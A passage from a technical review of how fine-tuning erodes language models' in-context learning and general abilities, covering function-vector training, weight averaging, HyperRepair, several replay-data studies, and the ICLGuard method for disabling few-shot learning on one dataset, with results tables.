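Anchoring activations falls between the two. The penalty compares numbers inside the original and fine-tuned models as they process the same text, so it can protect a mechanism directly if the developer knows which activations matter. He and Hu chose attention weights. Another option is to anchor the activations that represent the task a model has inferred from its demonstrations.

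### Function vectors

A function vector is a list of numbers that represents such a task inside the model. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, extract one as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts for one task, each with ten correct demonstrations. Record what every attention head outputs at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts.
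2. Shuffle the labels in the demonstrations, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Replace one head's output with its stored average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Select the ten heads with the largest average effect across several tasks, and add their stored averages together. The sum is the function vector.

Adding a task's vector to the activations in a middle layer can replace demonstrations in the prompt. When Jiang and colleagues added the vector for antonyms to Llama-2-7B-chat, the model became much better at giving antonyms without any examples in its prompt. The vector for translation into Spanish also worked, while random vectors had almost no effect.

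One study used function vectors to examine models that learn several tasks in succession. It fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on series of five tasks, with 1,000 examples per task, using LoRA on the query and value matrices. One series contained only classification tasks, another only tasks that require longer written answers, and a third mixed the two. After each series, the study evaluated the models on four general tests, both without demonstrations and with five.

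LoRA did not protect in-context learning in these experiments. The five-shot average fell by 4.7 to 19.6 points across the 12 combinations of model and series, and it always fell further than the zero-shot average. Llama-2-7B-chat had the largest drop. After the classification series, its score on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test of how everyday scenes continue, fell from 57.9 to 47.4 zero-shot and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five demonstrations, which is about the level of guessing.

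On HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and the instruction-following test Alpaca, five-shot performance was generally lower when a task's function vector had moved further from its original direction. Performance was much less closely related to the distance between the old and new weights or to the similarity of the last layer's activations. This supports anchoring the ten heads rather than all the weights.

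### Training with function vectors

The training method that follows from this adds two terms to the loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>FV</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>KL</sub>.

*L*<sub>FV</sub> sums the squared changes in the ten heads' outputs, at the last token of each training input, since the model began training on the current task. It discourages training on the new task from changing how the model recognises tasks.

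*L*<sub>KL</sub> is a KL divergence that pulls the fine-tuned model towards the probabilities the earlier model produces for the same input when the new task's function vector is added at layer 9. Adding the vector makes the earlier model behave somewhat as if its input included demonstrations of the new task, so the term conflicts less with the training labels than an ordinary KL penalty would. Jiang and colleagues tried several weights and settled on α<sub>1</sub> = 1 and α<sub>2</sub> = 0.08.

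The developer with the insurance claims could build both terms from labelled claims and the original model. Finding the ten heads requires a few other datasets, but the developer only has to do this once per model, and those datasets don't have to include the protected tasks.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B-chat, first with ordinary LoRA and then with the two terms added. Each general score averages six tests. TRACE is a public series of tasks that includes classification, summarisation, code and mathematics.

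| Training series | General, zero-shot | General, five-shot | Fine-tuned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Written answers | 45.5 → 53.3 | 39.9 → 55.2 | 21.1 → 24.2 |
| Classification | 51.9 → 55.9 | 54.6 → 59.8 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
| Mixed | 48.0 → 52.9 | 47.8 → 52.6 | 52.6 → 58.4 |
| TRACE | 50.3 → 54.2 | 52.6 → 58.9 | 27.1 → 34.4 |

Llama-2-7B-chat gained even more on the five-shot tests in all four series. Its score was 54.4 before training. After the classification series, it was 27.7 with ordinary LoRA and 53.2 with the two added terms. Across the four series, the score with the method ranged from 49.9 to 54.3.

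The method also improved results when combined with EWC and other ways of limiting forgetting, although not on every measure. Adding it to EWC on TRACE lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's average on the fine-tuned tasks by 8.8 points. With ordinary LoRA, Mistral-7B's zero-shot general score fell by 2.4 points on the mixed series and 1.5 on TRACE, but its five-shot score rose on both.

Each general test had at most 190 questions. The average of six such tests has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gains of 15 or 25 points. The gain of 4.8 points on Llama-3's mixed series is less certain. The experiments also compared only prompts with and without demonstrations, not demonstrations with correct and wrong labels. They show that demonstrations stopped harming the model and became useful again, but the demonstrations could mainly be helping it recognise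 a familiar task and its format. The experiments do not show whether the method preserves the model's ability to learn arbitrary labels.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A developer who has already finished fine-tuning can still move the model part of the way back. If *W*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>1</sub> are the original and fine-tuned weights, interpolation gives

*W*(α) = (1 − α)*W*<sub>0</sub> + α*W*<sub>1</sub>.

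For LoRA, interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights amounts to multiplying the adapter by α, since (1 − α)*W* + α(*W* + *AB*) = *W* + α*AB*. The developer can try several values of α in an afternoon and choose between them using a separate set of questions.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on the LoRA models from the three five-task series, with an "averaging ratio" of 0.2, though they don't specify which of the two models it applies to. These are the five-shot general scores:

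| Model and series | Original | Ordinary LoRA | Averaged weights | Function-vector training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, written answers | 54.4 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, classification | 54.4 | 27.7 | 44.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, mixed | 54.4 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, written answers | 60.6 | 39.9 | 47.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, classification | 60.6 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 59.8 |
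| Llama-3-8B, mixed | 60.6 | 47.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 |

Averaging recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the loss without further training. It also raised the score on the fine-tuned tasks in five of the six cases and lowered it by only 0.2 in the sixth. Function-vector training usually recovered more, but a developer has to choose it before fine-tuning starts.

Other models can show a similarly favourable trade-off. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an image-text model on one collection of bird photographs. At α = 0.5, one of the model's scores on a second bird collection rose from 71.6 to 82.3, and the matching score on the first collection from 91.1 to 91.5.

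The behaviour of the averaged model need not lie halfway between those of the two originals. In the worked case of Lee and colleagues' linear model, with **x** = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), averaging the pretrained and fully fine-tuned weights equally gives **v**<sub>21</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>/2, *q* = 1/2 and **Q**<sub>11</sub> = **I**/2, with *v*<sub>22</sub> still 1. The zero-shot prediction is then 0.5 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 1.5, which is higher than either original model's prediction (0 and 1). With many demonstrations of the opposite task, the averaged model predicts −0.25. The correct answer is −1 and the fully fine-tuned model predicts 0, so averaging restores only a quarter of the response to demonstrations. Developers should therefore test intermediate values of α instead of assuming that the best one is in the middle.

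### HyperRepair

Averaging applies the same compromise to every prompt, including those about the fine-tuned task. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small network that corrects the model only when a prompt seems to need it.

The small network has about 10 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model. It reads activations from six of the model's layers and computes a correction *c*, which the model adds to its final activations *h* just before they become token probabilities:

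*h*<sub>repaired</sub> = *h* + *g*(*x*)*c*.

The gate *g*(*x*) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt *x*. When it is 0, the output is exactly the fine-tuned model's. The correction is trained on labelled examples from general benchmarks, and the gate is trained to approach 1 on those benchmarks and 0 on prompts from the fine-tuned task.

Training a new repair for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Tang and colleagues train another network to generate them:

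1. Fine-tune the same base model separately on nine tasks, and train a repair for each of the nine resulting models.
2. Run each fine-tuned model and the base model on 150 general prompts without answers. The average change in activations at each layer is the fine-tuned model's "fingerprint".
3. Train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is another network's weights, to produce the right repair from each fingerprint.
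4. For a model fine-tuned on a tenth task, compute its fingerprint and let the hypernetwork generate a repair. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no examples of the tenth task.

The main experiment used three tasks that the hypernetwork had not been trained on: sorting contract clauses, recognising spoken commands and answering questions about a passage that require arithmetic. The general score is the average over 15 benchmarks in knowledge, common sense, mathematics and coding.

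| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Best competing method | HyperRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 | 51.2 |

Tang and colleagues report that HyperRepair reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the tasks they were tuned for. Based on the scores in the table, the fine-tuned models were already at about 82% of the original general score without any repair.

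Some of the improvement is also new learning. The repairs were trained on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks, with substitute data for one of the coding tests, and several scores ended up well above the original model's. For example, Qwen originally scored 51.4 on the ARC-Challenge science exam, then 59.9 after fine-tuning on the arithmetic questions and 70.4 after HyperRepair. But Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0 to 28.1 after fine-tuning on contract clauses, and repair raised it only to 28.4.

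Most of the repair seems to be the same for all the models. When Tang and colleagues gave every Qwen model the same correction network, without fingerprints, the average general score was 2.2 points lower than with HyperRepair, which had gained 7 points, so about 5 of those points remained. A provider with many models built on one base could therefore start with a shared repair.

Tang and colleagues ran the benchmarks with their standard prompts, some of which included demonstrations, but didn't test in-context learning separately. A repair might fail on an unfamiliar few-shot task if the prompt is too unlike the benchmarks to open the gate, or if the gate opens and adds a correction learned for other tasks.

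### Erased or only suppressed?

These repairs would be surprising if fine-tuning had destroyed the abilities in question. Jiang and colleagues argue that it usually hasn't. They treat a model's answer as the result of two steps, inferring the task θ from the prompt and then carrying it out on the input *x*:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> *P*(answer | *x*, θ) *P*(θ | prompt).

Suppose a model that classifies 95% of film reviews correctly starts treating half of them as insurance claims and answering "Approve" or "Reject". Its accuracy falls to 47.5% because it chooses the wrong task half the time, even though it can still recognise sentiment as well as before. On this account, learning new tasks makes a model less likely to choose old ones but doesn't remove its ability to do them.

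To test the idea, researchers added a task's original function vector to the fine-tuned model as it answered. This raised HellaSwag scores by an average of 7.3 points in one setting. The result is weaker than it looks, because they reported the best of five layers and because a function vector can also improve a model that has forgotten nothing. They got stronger evidence by subtracting the function vector of the task just learned, which raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1 even though the vector came from a different task. Performance also sometimes recovered without any change to the function vectors. Llama-2-7B-chat's score on counting objects dropped to 67% of its original value during one series of fine-tuning tasks, then rose to 122% after two more tasks.

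The chat-template results of Wang, Bai and colleagues support the same conclusion, since removing the template improved retrieval with the weights unchanged. HyperRepair adds some indirect evidence. Fine-tuning on spoken commands lowered Qwen's score on a mathematics benchmark from 39.3 to zero, and the repair brought it back to 35.8. A network of 10 million parameters is unlikely to have learned that much mathematics, so the fine-tuned model probably still had the ability but no longer produced usable answers. Weight averaging is less informative because it partly restores the old weights, which would help whether or not the fine-tuned model had lost the ability.

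None of this rules out real erasure. In Lee and colleagues' linear model, training all the weights on zero-shot prompts sets **Q**<sub>11</sub> to zero, and no choice of demonstrations can then restore the match between them and the new input. Large models may have both kinds of damage. The function-vector experiments mostly use tasks the model already knew, such as choosing a plausible ending for a story, where it only has to select the right ability. Learning what "foo" and "bar" mean from four examples depends on a mechanism that compares inputs and copies labels, and a stored function vector can't replace that mechanism for a task the model has never seen.

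Before retraining, a developer can check for suppression by repeating the arbitrary-label test without the chat template, with a clearer instruction or with more demonstrations. If the in-context gap returns, the mechanism is still there and changing the prompt may be enough. If it doesn't, the cause could still be suppression that these prompts don't remove, so the next step is to try a smaller α.

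## Adding replay data: sources, amount and training objective

Adding replay data during fine-tuning may avoid the need to repair the model afterwards. Several studies show that this preserves general accuracy, but only one of the replay studies below measured few-shot learning directly, and its results varied widely between languages.

### The combined loss

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the training loss as

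*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + λ*L*<sub>replay</sub>.

*L*<sub>new</sub> is the ordinary loss on the fine-tuned task, *L*<sub>replay</sub> is the loss on the replay text, and λ sets the weight of replay. *L*<sub>replay</sub> can be next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the replay text. It can instead be the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities at each position in that text, which makes replay a form of output anchoring.

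The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a copy of the original model and test it on the protected tasks, or on substitutes for them.
2. Collect or generate the replay text, and keep all test items out of it.
3. Choose ρ, the share of replay in each batch, and λ.
4. Train on the mixture.
5. Test the fine-tuned task and the protected tasks again. If the balance is poor, change ρ or λ and repeat, using separate test items for the final measurement.

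### An illustrative batch

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose each batch for the insurance model has 24 claims and 8 replay texts, so ρ = 0.25. The average loss is 0.70 per claim and 2.40 per replay text. With λ = 0.25, the combined loss is

0.70 + 0.25 × 2.40 = 1.30.

A simpler program might pool the 32 sequences and average their losses, which gives (24 × 0.70 + 8 × 2.40)/32 = 1.125. This is equivalent, apart from an overall scale, to setting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1/3 here.

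The result is very different if the program averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. Suppose the answer to a claim is one token and a replay text has 300. The batch then has 24 tokens of new-task answers and 2,400 tokens of replay, so replay makes up 99% of the average and the model barely learns to sort claims. Averaging within each sequence first avoids this. The effect of a 25% replay share therefore depends heavily on how the program averages the loss.

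### Four sources of replay text

The sources differ mainly in what the defender must possess:

| Source | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Original training data | Access to the data, which most developers of open-weight models do not publish |
| Generic web text | A public collection that roughly resembles the original data |
| Text generated by the unmodified model | A copy of the original model, and for some methods a set of instructions or task descriptions |
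| Prompts containing demonstrations | Labelled datasets for tasks other than those in the final test |

KL replay also requires the original model, or its stored probabilities, whatever the source of the text.

Prompts containing demonstrations are the only replay source certain to give the model practice in using demonstrations, but they are also the least tested. Lee and colleagues' auxiliary few-shot loss used demonstrations of the fine-tuned task, and He and Hu reported no random-label results for their runs anchored on few-shot prompts. The evidence for the other three sources is much better, though most of it concerns general accuracy.

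### Text generated by the model itself

A language model can produce text much like the text it learned from, so replay may not need the original data. Marek and colleagues first tested this on a model with 2 million parameters, which learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers (e.g. "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6"), reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Under ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. To prevent this, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. Training on these alongside the new examples eliminated the forgetting.

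The small model's replay data covered only a few narrow tasks. For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replay with the KL loss gave the least forgetting, and model-generated text worked about as well as the original data. The next-token loss did only slightly worse. LoRA learned less than standard fine-tuning and, contrary to its reputation, also forgot more.

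Replay cannot help much if the model has no capacity left to learn new information. In another experiment, models with 6 million parameters learned English and then Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but after 17,000 tokens per parameter, any improvement in Spanish made the model's English worse, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two languages. Some modern models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, but they are far larger, so it is unclear how soon they would reach the same limit.

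Marek and colleagues measured arithmetic accuracy, loss on pretraining text and scores on general benchmarks. They did not measure few-shot learning.

### Next-token loss or KL divergence

The two losses behave differently even on text from the original model. Suppose the original model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2 at some position, and the fine-tuned model still agrees. The KL divergence is zero and exerts no pull. Next-token loss depends on which word the replay text happens to contain. If it is "Positive", the gradient for that word's score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and training raises the score. If it is "Negative", the gradient is +0.8 and training lowers it. Since the original model writes "Positive" 80% of the time, the average is

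0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

On self-generated text, next-token loss therefore pushes the model in the same direction as KL on average, but with more noise. On text from other sources, it may push in a different direction. For example, if "Negative" is the next token in half of the cases, the average gradient is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3, and replay moves the model away from its original behaviour.

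This may explain a result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a hardware description language, and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so they used data from another model, OLMo 3, instead. KL replay removed almost all of the forgetting, whether the text came from OLMo's data or from Llama. With next-token loss on OLMo's data, the model forgot more than it did without replay.

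KL is therefore the safer choice for replay text that the original model didn't generate. Next-token loss may be good enough for text that it did generate, and avoids running the original model again during training.

### Prompting a chat model for replay text

Marek and colleagues generated replay text by giving the chat model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. The samples included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Other researchers call such output context-free synthetic data. It resembles pretraining text but has little in common with people's conversations with the model.

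Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, compared this source with answers to instructions. They fine-tuned three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts, from either engineering documents or biomedical articles. Each original model also answered 9,600 general instructions once, and these answers became replay data. The forgetting score is the average decline on five benchmarks, with any gain counted as zero. All figures are averages over six combinations of model and subject, in percentage points:

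| Replay text | Replay loss | New facts gained | Change in instruction-following | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new answers themselves | KL | 14.0 | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Model's text without an instruction | KL | 15.6 | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| Instructions with the dataset's answers | Next-token | 15.7 | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| Instructions with the model's answers | Next-token | 15.0 | −4.0 | 3.1 |
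| Instructions with the model's answers | KL | 15.5 | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The last two rows differ by 0.7 points in forgetting and 1.4 in instruction-following, so the type of loss mattered fairly little when the original model wrote the replay text. The source of the answers mattered more. With next-token loss and the same instructions, forgetting was 3.1 points with the model's answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. The second row is not quite a fair comparison, because the new answers were short and KL was applied at only about a tenth as many positions.

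Much of the damage looks like the format specialisation that Wang and colleagues found in mT5. Without replay, the median response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. A model asked for a letter encouraging a friend to vote replied with one sentence. But the MMLU score, which is calculated from the probabilities of the answer options rather than from a written response, fell by only 0.4 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed almost all of this damage.

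The replay instructions covered instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, which overlap with the five benchmarks. This overlap may partly explain why they worked better than text without an instruction, and Shi and colleagues say that whether replay protects abilities missing from the replay data remains untested. The researchers did not measure few-shot learning separately. Replay that restores long, well-formatted answers could raise every score in the table without restoring the model's use of labels in its prompt.

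### Choosing what to rehearse

A model can also generate replay from a short list of tasks. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, call their method Task-Bank Self-Replay. The bank is a set of entries, each with a task's name, a description and optional demonstrations. The method works as follows:

1. Select entries from the bank, either all of them or a subset. Selection can be random, or the model can choose after reading the descriptions. It can also receive a description of the new task and a few of its training examples.
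2. Give the frozen original model each selected description, and ask it to write a multiple-choice question with four options and an answer. A program checks the format but does not verify the answer.
3. Mix the generated questions with the new task's examples and fine-tune with next-token loss.
4. Test the model on tasks that were absent from the bank.

The bank contained MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). When Qwen3-4B learned C-STANCE, a three-way test of the stance a text takes, the accuracies were as follows, in per cent:

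| Test | Original | New task only | Task-Bank Self-Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE (new task) | 52.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| MMLU (in bank) | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| HellaSwag (in bank) | 73.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 |
| BoolQ (in bank) | 85.1 | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 87.7 | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 60.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 83.6 | 79.6 | 84.3 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic stories | 32.0 | 30.3 | 35.1 |

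Without replay, scores on common-sense, reading and science questions fell by 4 to 7 points, while MMLU hardly changed. Replay restored scores on the four tasks outside the replay bank as well as on those in it. Replaying only one task did little for those four, and their scores still fell by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.3 without replay. Variety in the replay data therefore seems to matter, though all four tasks are familiar kinds of question and three have fixed answer options.

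The pattern was similar when Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on medical exam questions. Without replay, their average scores on the four tasks outside the bank fell by 6.0, 4.4 and 3.5 points. With Task-Bank Self-Replay, all three averages rose slightly above the original scores, although each model still lost between 0.4 and 1.0 points on its worst task.

The damage depended at least as much on the learning rate. In a separate experiment without replay, Qwen3-1.7B gained 12 points on C-STANCE at a rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> and lost almost nothing on the four other tasks. At 10<sup>−5</sup>, it lost 2 points on C-STANCE and an average of 28 on the others. Trying lower rates first may therefore show that a large replay set is unnecessary.

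Average accuracy can also hide forgetting. When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical exam questions, its answers to the four tasks outside the bank changed from right to wrong on 3.56% of all test items and from wrong to right on 3.61%, averaged over two runs, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. Cho and colleagues therefore report retention, the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. At 4 billion parameters, retention was 95.7% when the model was shown the new task and chose two bank entries, and 92.9% when the entries were chosen at random. Letting the model choose gave no advantage in the two smaller models. Using all four entries gave 96.0%, so a developer with a short list can replay all of it.

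Letting a model add its own entries looks riskier. In a pilot with one seed, Qwen3-1.7B's SVAMP score fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, and the scoring program found no number in 303 of 512 answers, up from 92. Answers in both the new task and the generated replay were option letters, which may have discouraged numerical answers. The pilot had no control run, so it cannot show whether the added entries caused the drop.

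Cho and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from few-shot demonstrations. In one experiment, they gave the original model demonstrations to help it answer replay questions, but only to create the replay data. A model can retain high performance on familiar questions and still have a smaller in-context gap.

### How much replay to add

A small share of replay data can be enough when the new data resemble the old. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that even 1% replay significantly reduced forgetting, though a larger change in the data required more replay for the same protection. The paper measured forgetting by the loss on the original pretraining data, so its results do not establish the share needed to preserve few-shot learning.

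It also matters whether replay adds to the new examples or replaces some of them. Cho and colleagues kept the total at 256 examples and replaced 59 medical questions with generated replay. The largest loss outside the bank shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on the medical exam also fell, from 1.17 to 0.49 points. With 512 test questions and two seeds per method, differences this small could easily be noise.

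Keeping all the new examples and adding replay can improve the new task itself, according to Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained 150-million-parameter models on generic web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, with different amounts of web text mixed into the second stage. To express the gain, they estimated how much more new-task data ordinary fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss. The best replay share was worth 1.87 times as much data for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. (One figure caption assigns the 1.87 to mathematics.)

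They suggest that replay reduces both overfitting to a small dataset and a spike in the loss at the start of fine-tuning. Replay helped most when pretraining had included none of the new kind of data, and it no longer helped when three quarters of that data had already appeared in pretraining.

The larger experiments used 8-billion-parameter models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations. Its accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised that by up to 4.5%. The base version learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replaying generic web text raised its accuracy on a Basque common-sense test by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang measured performance on the new tasks and, in the small models, loss on generic text. They did not test whether replay preserved few-shot learning.

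Adding replay data without removing any new examples lengthens training. If replay makes up a fraction ρ of the training mix, the number of steps grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is 1.33 for ρ = 0.25 and 2 for ρ = 0.5.

Values of λ do not carry over from one study to another. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 in their mathematics experiment, with replay batches a quarter the size of the new-task batches. Shi and colleagues used equal numbers of new and replay sequences and tried 0, 0.25, 1 and 4. The best balance was at 0.25, which reduced forgetting in Qwen3-4B from 20.3 to 1.4 points. At 4, forgetting was slightly lower, but the model learned a quarter less of the new material. A developer has to run a similar comparison and should also measure the in-context gap.

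### The study that tested in-context learning

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) measured how replay affects learning from demonstrations. The researchers continued pretraining several base models on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian text, with and without English web text as 20% of the data.

Their test, Copain, contains no instructions. A prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", then ask the model to complete "19, 81, 88:". The model has to infer from the demonstrations that it should pick the largest number. Other tasks ask for the smallest or median number, the only odd or even one, or the first or last letter in the alphabet. Accuracies are in per cent:

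| Model and new language | Original | With English replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 44.7 | 43.4 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 49.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 41.3 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 51.9 | 50.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 44.7 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 44.7 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

For Basque, English replay preserved nearly all of the original score. The replay data was ordinary web text, while the test used few-shot prompts about lists of numbers, so replay can protect some in-context learning without copying the test's format. Llama 3.1 lost little even without replay. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to the model being better at Basque from the start, which made the change of data less abrupt.

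The Arabic and Indonesian results look worse when compared with random copying. Five of the seven tasks use lists of three items and two use lists of four, so a model that copied a random item would average (5 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/4)/7, or about 31%. The original Llama 2 7B scored only 14 points above that level. With English replay, the model scored less than 2 points above random copying after training on Arabic, and no higher than random copying after training on Indonesian. The average could hide success on one or two tasks, but replay clearly failed to preserve most of the ability. Scores far below 31% probably mean that the model often failed to return an item from the list.

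Perplexity, the usual training measure of how poorly a model predicts new text, did not reveal how much replay mattered. For Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Basque was 3.35 with English replay and 3.58 without it, even though the Copain scores differed by 23 points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, perplexity was slightly better without replay.

Most of the harm came at the start of training. When Llama 2 7B was trained on Basque without English, its Copain score fell to almost zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly. Its weights moved further in the first 10 steps than in the whole run with English. Including English only in the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout. The final Copain score was 42.9% for Basque and 39.7% for Arabic, and the Arabic score was 7 points higher than with English throughout. A developer should therefore include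 replay from the first step and run a few-shot test within the first hundred steps, early enough to stop and change the mixture.

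## Using surrogate data when in-context learning is switched off for one dataset

In Elhady and colleagues' Basque runs, ordinary English text preserved most of the ability to learn from demonstrations. A developer can also build few-shot prompts from text that the original model generates. *ICLGuard* (Si, Backes and Zhang, 2024) used such prompts to stand in for all other tasks while switching off in-context learning for one blocked dataset.

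The experiments used LLaMA, OPT and Cerebras-GPT, which date from 2022 and 2023. No one appears to have published a replication on a newer model, so this is an early result.

### Why an owner might want this

Si and colleagues give the example of a model owner who must stop people from using the model to classify the sentiment of a particular political group's tweets. Removing those tweets from the training data would not be enough, because users can put tweets and labels in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) similarly points out that after a model is trained to forget something, a user can supply that knowledge again in a prompt.

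The idea of blocking one dataset comes from non-transferable learning, which *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) describes as reshaping what a model generalises to. An earlier method made an image classifier work on one collection of handwritten digits and fail on another. ICLGuard, by contrast, permits everything except the blocked dataset.

### The algorithm

The owner needs the original model and about 100 examples from the blocked dataset, perhaps from usage logs or from whoever requested the block. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

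1. Make 40 different sets of 16 labelled demonstrations from the blocked dataset. Combine each set with each of the 100 examples, for 4,000 prompts.
2. Run the original model on these prompts and record its probabilities for the next token. Set the probability of every label word to zero. Si and colleagues call the result a distorted soft label.
3. Sample 100 texts from the original model and build another 4,000 prompts from them in the same way, with random labels in the demonstrations. These are the surrogate prompts. Record the original model's probabilities and leave them unchanged.
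4. Add a LoRA adapter of rank 8 and train it for 20 epochs.

The training loss is the sum of three parts:

*L* = *L*<sub>disable</sub> + *L*<sub>maintenance</sub> + *L*<sub>utility</sub>.

Let *P*<sub>*i*</sub> be the original model's probability for token *i*, *P̂*<sub>*i*</sub> the distorted version and *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> the probability from the model in training. Written as quantities to minimise, the first two parts are

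*L*<sub>disable</sub> = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P̂*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> on the blocked prompts, and

*L*<sub>maintenance</sub> = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *P*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> on the surrogate prompts.

The maintenance loss differs from the KL divergence *D*(*P*‖*Q*) only by a constant, so it amounts to output anchoring on few-shot prompts. The utility loss instead anchors activations, comparing those of the two models in every second layer as they process ordinary text without demonstrations.

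### One surrogate prompt from start to finish

Here is a made-up surrogate prompt, with two demonstrations instead of 16:

```
The ferry leaves twice a day in summer. Label: negative
She kept the letters in a tin box. Label: positive
The new library opens in March. Label:
```

The original model wrote all three sentences, and a program chose the two labels at random. Si and colleagues do not specify which set of labels the program chose from, so the example assumes it used those of the blocked dataset. The last sentence has no correct label and doesn't need one, because the target is whatever the original model predicts.

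Suppose the disable loss has already made the model in training reluctant to produce these label words anywhere. The gradient for each token's score is the model's current probability minus the target:

| Next token | Original model (target) | Model in training | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| neutral | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| negative | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.65 |

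A negative gradient means training raises the score, so this prompt restores all three labels. The maintenance loss is about 2.20 here and would fall to 1.25 if the two models agreed exactly.

Each surrogate text appears after 40 different sets of demonstrations. Wherever the original model's probabilities change with the demonstrations, the trained model has to reproduce the change. This should make it less likely to ignore demonstrations altogether. But random labels follow no rule, so the surrogate prompts do little to train the model to infer one from demonstrations.

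For a blocked prompt, suppose the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80, "neutral" 0.12, "negative" 0.03 and everything else 0.05. The distorted target sets the three labels to zero and leaves everything else at 0.05, which the formula does not rescale to 1. Without rescaling, the gradient for "positive" starts at only 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the blocked prompts that the original model answers most confidently have the least influence. When reproducing the method, it is worth checking whether the target is rescaled, because this changes the balance between the disable and maintenance losses.

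The disable loss also doesn't determine how the model ranks the labels. The accuracy test compares the labels only with one another, so a model that gave "positive" a probability of 0.0003 and the other two labels 0.0001 each would still be counted as correct when "positive" was the right answer. Si and colleagues expected the labels to become equally likely, but accuracy has to be measured to know whether it has fallen.

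### LLaMA-13B with one dataset blocked

The main experiments used LLaMA-13B and four datasets: sentences from financial news labelled by sentiment, SST-2 film reviews, TREC questions and AG News topics. Si and colleagues blocked each dataset in turn. Accuracies are in per cent:

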